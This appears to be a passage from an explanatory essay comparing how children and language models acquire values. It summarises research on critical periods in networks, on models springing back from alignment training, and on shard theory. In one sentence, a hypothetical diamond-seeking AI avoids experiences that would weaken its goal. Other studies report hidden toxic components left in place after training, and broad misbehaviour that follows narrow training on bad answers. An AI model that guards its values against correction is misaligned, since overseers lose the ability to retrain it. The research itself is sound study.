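Relearning can reveal traces that a test of current ability misses. Children adopted from abroad usually lose their first language completely and learn to speak the new one about as well as other native speakers. Yet in brain scans, people adopted from China into French-speaking families respond to Mandarin more like Mandarin speakers than like people who know only French. Korean-born adoptees in Sweden and the Netherlands have also relearned the distinctions between Korean speech sounds unusually fast. But adoptees in Sweden scored below other Swedish speakers on judgements of Korean grammar.

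Many researchers attribute such traces to a critical period, when the growing brain is especially easy to shape. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) reproduced the pattern in neural networks, which don't mature. They trained speech-recognition models on one language, then switched them abruptly to another. They kept the learning rate from falling later in training, to make sure that early learning didn't last merely because the network had become slower to change.

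After only 4,000 training steps in French, the internal activity of models that had started with German was almost useless for recognising German. A German decoder using that activity predicted the next piece of a word correctly 25.9% of the time, compared with 25.4% when the researchers shuffled the audio. The models that switched to French eventually reached 93.6% accuracy in French, compared with 93.7% for models trained only on French.

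Differences remained inside the network. Linear probes identified German speech sounds more accurately in the adoptee models than in the French-only ones, and the advantage was largest in the first four of the 12 layers that process the audio. Plantinga and colleagues also compared how the models represented the similarities among 500 recordings of German. They used a scale where 0% is the similarity expected between a French model and a German one, and 100% is that expected between two models of the same language. The adoptee models levelled off at about 8% in the early layers. Most of that 8% may not be specific to German, because models that had switched from English to French reached about 6%.

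The relearning test distinguished better between the two explanations. When the researchers trained all the models on German, the adoptee models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models, and in 12.8% fewer than models that had started with English. Earlier training on German therefore helped in a way that earlier training on English, a related language, did not. Replacing the adoptee models' first four layers with those of a French-only model reduced the advantage more than replacing later layers did.

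More early training did not always leave a bigger trace. In three of the four language pairs tested, the trace was largest after roughly 5,000 to 6,700 training steps in the first language, and slightly smaller after more steps.

Plantinga and colleagues suggest that the early layers resist change because all the later layers depend on them. If the same is true of other networks, a value attached to a concept such as "animal" or "honest" might be easier to overwrite than the perceptual distinctions beneath it, because it probably depends on later layers, where the speech models kept almost no trace of their first language. The patients with Alzheimer's disease fit this idea, since sensitivity to movement appears in infancy and knowledge of biology is built on top of it. But Plantinga and colleagues did not test higher-level abilities such as grammar, and French replaced the models' German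 rather than refining it.

### Do language models spring back?

Jiaming Ji and colleagues proposed in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that language models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity and base their argument for it on data compression.

Training a model to predict text is equivalent to training it to compress that text, because if the model gives a token a probability of p, storing that token takes −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it does best overall by prioritizing the patterns that account for most of its data.

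Alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make a model helpful and safe, uses far less data than pretraining. Ji and colleagues consider what happens when a small amount of new data is added to both. Under their assumptions, the two fits change in inverse proportion to the amount of data behind them:

change in fit to alignment data ≈ k × change in fit to pretraining data

This compares only the sizes of the changes. The ratio k is the amount of pretraining data divided by the amount of alignment data, so with a trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 million tokens of alignment training, k is 10,000. Ji and colleagues compare the relationship to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

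The theorem describes an ideal compressor that fits all its data together, but developers train real models in stages and usually stop showing them the earlier data. In this way the ideal compressor is more like Brennan and colleagues' counting agent than their networks without replay. The theorem gives a reason to expect elasticity but can't show that real models have it.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models and saved copies along the way. They then trained early copies on answers written by later ones, and later copies on answers written by early ones. Training error was consistently lower when later copies were trained on early copies' answers, which suggests that moving back towards the pretrained model was easier than moving forward. The error could also have been lower because the early copies' answers were more predictable.

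In another experiment, they trained models to write positive film reviews or safe answers, then on examples of the opposite. Models given more of the first training scored higher at the start of the second but fell faster, and the fall slowed near the pretrained model's level. Larger models and models with more pretraining data also fell faster. Elasticity predicts this, but the second round of training directly taught the opposite behaviour, and a model that starts higher has further to fall. It is better evidence when the trained behaviour fades under harmless training, because that data doesn't teach the old behaviour.

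In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues showed how old behaviour can remain after training. They compared the internals of a small language model before and after DPO training to make it less toxic. The components that promoted toxic words were almost unchanged. The model had learned to avoid activating them, and the researchers could bring the toxicity back by making a few of them easier to activate. This is closer to suppression than anything psychologists can observe directly in people.

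If models return to what they learned in pretraining, they should not return to something that was removed from it. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2025 by filtering text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data. Their models resisted as many as 10,000 steps of later training meant to teach them the missing material. The study tested knowledge, though, and a model may need much less training to acquire a preference than to learn a science.

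In the study by Tice and colleagues, post-training eroded the preference for well-behaved AI least in the model trained on the most text about such AI. Elasticity would also explain this result, although timing is another possible explanation.

Models can also return to behaviour they learned after pretraining. In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that had begun to misbehave widely after training on a narrow set of bad answers. A few hundred harmless examples restored their good behaviour, much of which presumably came from post-training. The reversed political opinions that Liu and colleagues studied were also easier to bring back than to teach from scratch. Every large round of training may leave something that makes what it taught easier to recover, and pretraining may leave the most because it is the largest.

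### A trace or a fresh start?

An old response that returns under pressure may have persisted all along, or the learner may have produced it anew because it is the easiest one. The speech study could separate these possibilities because it included models that had never learned German. Psychologists can't easily find adults who never thought that moving things were alive, but they could compare adults who used the word "alive" differently as children, as the Indonesian and English speakers in Anggoro and colleagues' study did. If hesitation over plants comes from that old usage, Indonesian adults should hesitate less than American ones.

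Researchers could test whether a language model keeps a trace of an old value by training one copy to favour everything under a coarse concept and leaving a second copy without that value. They would then teach both copies the finer distinction and train the first until its choices matched those of the second. A test of their choices at this point would find no difference between the copies. Finally, they would train both copies to favour each of the two finer concepts separately. If the first copy learned faster for one or both concepts, a trace of the value would have carried over to those concepts.

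## How far can children be compared with models?

Findings about children are evidence about models, and vice versa, only if the two acquire values in similar ways. The most developed argument that they do is shard theory, which AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. They hold that people form their values within their lifetimes, as reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it.

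*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Turner worked, uses friendship as an example. When someone sees a friend smile, their brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has what Pope and Turner call a shard, an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations.

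In this theory, most of the brain's cortex starts out nearly blank and learns by predicting its next sensory input. Simple inborn reward circuits, which respond to things like sugar, then steer what it has learned. In an interview with AXRP, Pope compares the prediction to a language model's pretraining and the rewards to reinforcement learning. Pope also cites studies in which a linear formula predicted activity in the brain's language areas from a language model's internal activity on the same text. The predictions were much more accurate with a trained model than with an untrained one.

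These studies suggest that brains and models represent language in similar ways, but they don't show that the two attach values to those representations in similar ways. As evidence about values, Pope points out that blind people have much the same morals as sighted people despite very different sensory experience. But blind children grow up among the same people and hear the same rules as sighted children, so they may miss little that matters for learning morality.

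### How could a value survive a change of concepts?

According to shard theory, rewards act on whatever concepts the learner already has. Turner imagines an AI that first learns what diamonds are from pictures and text, and is then rewarded for approaching them. Its other concepts keep changing as it learns more, but whenever its concept of a diamond leads it to a diamond, the reward strengthens decisions that use that concept. A newer concept is unlikely to replace the old one, which already leads to reward. Eventually the AI may understand its training well enough to avoid experiences that would make it care less about diamonds.

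This AI never needs an exact definition of a diamond, because it values typical diamonds most and can keep seeking those. By the same reasoning, the girl should keep caring about dogs whatever she learns about which things are alive. The theory is less helpful about clouds, which may never have been typical living things for her.

In *General alignment properties*, Turner points out that children still care about animals after learning that animals consist of cells. By contrast, an agent that recognised diamonds only by their atoms could lose its goal if it adopted a physics without atoms. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent might lose its goal in a similar way. But cells are an easy test, because learning about them doesn't change which things children count as animals, whereas learning about life moves trees into the category of living things and clouds out of it.

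*Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* objects that the AI might come to value glittering things, or being near diamonds, rather than diamonds. Turner replies that it could value these in addition to diamonds, but agrees that failing to attach the value to the right concept is one of the main ways the plan could go wrong. To prevent this, Turner proposes penalising the AI for approaching sapphires and other shiny objects, which is much like moving the coin in CoinRun.

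*Sharp left turn discourse an opinionated review* raises a different doubt about whether a trained motivation such as obedience would hold up if an AI kept changing its own concepts. Turner's story doesn't settle this, because for most of the story the AI is still being rewarded for finding diamonds while its concepts change.

Other accounts give reward a smaller role. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) speculates that values are mainly concepts that people learn through language, that carry good or bad associations, and that become tied to behaviour partly through reward. If so, a child could learn that cruelty is bad before anyone praises them for kindness, much as a language model can favour "love" or "freedom" before anyone trains it on preferences. *Shard theory is it true for humans* objects that shard theory leaves out top-down influences on learning. For instance, one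 conversation about pigs might change what a child thinks of bacon, without any reward.

### Does it matter that values are partly heritable?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in 2022 that shard theory gives genes too small a role. Heritability is the share of the differences among people in a population that genetic differences account for. Miller cited a review of studies covering more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability across all traits was 49%. For political values, it is about 40%. Heritability also often rises with age, as it does for helpful behaviour between ages 2 and 7. Miller argued that it should fall if genes only set up a few simple rewards before birth and experience determines the rest.

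Pope accepts that genes may account for about half of the differences between people in a typical value, but thinks they work mainly through the reward circuits. Someone whose genes make sugar more rewarding will probably learn to love ice cream, although no gene encodes ice cream. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes how the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes similarly divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that sets the learning part's goals and rewards. The rise in heritability with age can fit this picture too. As people get older, they encounter more ideas and choose more of their surroundings, so their inborn leanings have more chances to show.

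Heritability therefore doesn't refute the claim that people learn their values. But the reply makes the theory harder to test, because differences in reward circuits could explain almost any pattern of heritability.

Genes also make children differ from models in a way that matters for refinement. In an experiment Pope describes, researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the researchers then injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer, although its water had never been pleasant to them. Their attitude reversed without any new experience of the sprayer, and probably without any change in their concept of it.

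Human values could also shift because the body matures, for instance at puberty. This might explain part of the rise in meat-eaters' approval of eating meat during adolescence. A network doesn't mature in this way, so any change in its values must come from its training or its input.

### Do networks have critical periods?

Researchers can use networks to test whether a developmental pattern, such as the critical period for language, comes from learning alone. From around adolescence, people find it harder to pick up a second language by immersion, and they seldom forget their first language even if they stop hearing it. By contrast, one study of people adopted as children from Korea into France found that they no longer recognised Korean, although some had lived in Korea for up to eight years.

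Some researchers attribute the critical period for language learning to the maturing brain, while others think that learning itself makes a network of neurons harder to change. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested the second explanation by training two kinds of small language model on English and either German or Finnish, with 600 million tokens of each language and six passes through the data.

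| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the second language late | Usually leads to lower proficiency | Worked as well as or better than learning both from the start |
| Losing contact with the first language after learning it well | Causes little forgetting after adolescence | Caused rapid and almost complete forgetting |

Training the models on the first language for 48 passes instead of six didn't prevent them from forgetting it, but continuing to train them on it alongside the second language did. The models therefore forgot like young children, even after the longer training, but they learned a second language late without the difficulty adults have.

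Constantinescu and colleagues could produce a more human pattern by making the models harder to change. After the first language, they trained the models to minimise

L(θ) = L₂(θ) + λR(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, L₂ is its error on the second language, and R is a penalty for changing weights that mattered for the first. A larger λ makes the model less changeable. With a moderate λ, the models kept much of their first language but learned the second less well. More training on the second language hardly helped, so the penalty limited how much they could learn and didn't just slow them down.

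So successful learning doesn't inevitably produce a critical period, though learning could still produce one in people. The models were also less capable than people. The GPT-2 versions chose the grammatical sentence in about 75% of pairs, compared with 89% agreement among people. Constantinescu and colleagues also reset the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, when the second language began. This is normal practice, but it may have made the models unusually easy to change. Plantinga and colleagues kept the rate from falling and also found almost complete forgetting, but relearning was faster.

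Networks that classify pictures can behave more like people. In 2019 Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto trained such networks first on pictures blurred roughly as cataracts would blur them, and then on sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, the networks never became as accurate as networks trained only on sharp pictures. Starting with upside-down pictures instead did not permanently reduce accuracy.

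These networks first learned from blurred pictures, which lack fine detail, and later did poorly at refining what they had learned. But in experiments by Stretcu and colleagues, training first with coarse labels on sharp pictures helped networks learn finer categories later. A network may need to see the details early, even if its first task doesn't require them.

None of these experiments involved values, and nobody has shown that people have a critical period for values. Still, the experiments suggest caution in using adults to predict what a network will retain. An adult can still know a first language after decades without speaking it, whereas a network may need continued training on something to retain it.

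### Who changes the concepts, and is anyone still teaching the value?

Children's values affect which concepts they refine. A girl who loves animals, for example, will ask about them, watch them and choose books about them. A language model does not choose what it learns from during pretraining, because developers select the text. It learns a distinction if doing so helps it predict that text. Reinforcement learning is closer to childhood in this respect, because the model learns partly from its own answers.

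Children and models also tend to learn in a different order. The girl cared about living things before she knew which things were alive. A language model usually has detailed concepts of animals, plants and clouds before post-training begins, so most of the values that developers deliberately teach it are attached to fairly fine concepts from the start. Preferences from pretraining are a better parallel to the girl's concern, because they can form while the model's concepts are still developing.

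Pope also points out that people's reward circuits work throughout their lives, while developers have usually added reinforcement learning only after pretraining. Parents keep telling a child to be gentle with the dog while she learns what a dog is. If she is still gentle at ten, her early attitude may have carried over to her new concept, or her parents may have taught it again for that concept. Most of the wash-out experiments on models removed the original lessons, so those models are like a child who moves to a household where nobody mentions being gentle.

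It would be fairer to compare children with a model that keeps receiving the lesson, like the one Minder and colleagues trained on reflections throughout pretraining. A child's attitude would be comparable with a value that survives wash-out only if the teaching stopped before her concept changed, and researchers can't ethically arrange that for something like kindness.

Models also learn from far more language than children do. Constantinescu and colleagues describe their data as human in scale, and Olmo 3's pretraining used nearly 10,000 times as many tokens as they used for each language. With so much text, a model can learn fine distinctions that a child never hears about. But a child learns about dogs by touching them, hearing them and sometimes being bitten by them. A new fact may affect a value learned from such experiences differently from one learned from text.

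### Can the learner notice a conflict?

A child who loves pigs and learns that bacon comes from them can notice the conflict and try to resolve it. In the AXRP interview, Pope suggests that people learn to prefer consistency in their beliefs, which can lead them to extend concern from people to animals. Pope thinks this kind of reflection also comes from shards, but ones that respond to a person's own thoughts instead of their surroundings.

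Each batch of training examples changes a neural network's weights a little, but training doesn't normally require the network to compare the new lesson with a value it learned earlier. Two conflicting habits can therefore persist as long as no training example involves both. Value systematization, Ngo's idea that agents absorb old values into simpler ones, may depend on the learner noticing such conflicts.

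Current models can detect a conflict when they reason in writing. But a girl who decides at dinner to stop eating pigs can remember her decision the next day, while a model's conclusion normally changes its weights only if developers train on it. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee that the value survives, since both people who eat meat and the models that Khursheed and colleagues trained have found ways to justify exceptions.

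### What can each kind of study measure?

Most of the studies of children only compare age groups. The counting lessons were an exception, but they lasted minutes, and a child may take years to rebuild a concept. By contrast, researchers can copy a model, train the copies on different data and compare them with the original.

However, experiments on models often train only one model per condition, as Tice and colleagues did. Asking that model more questions can't show whether another training run would give the same result, just as interviewing one child every day can't show what other children think. Researchers usually ask each child only a few questions, but their studies show how much children vary.

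Short answers are also a weak measure of values, since a model can endorse a charter it rarely follows, and a child can endorse equal sharing but keep most of the stickers. However, a child who gives away stickers has fewer left, while a model loses nothing by choosing the generous answer in a questionnaire.

Researchers could make the two kinds of study more alike by teaching the same distinction to randomly chosen children and to several separately trained models. They would ask both groups the same questions about the same cases before and after the lessons. They would repeat the questions after some months for the children and after unrelated training for the models. Each group would also need a task in which keeping the value meant giving something up, such as stickers for the children and points towards an assigned goal for the models.
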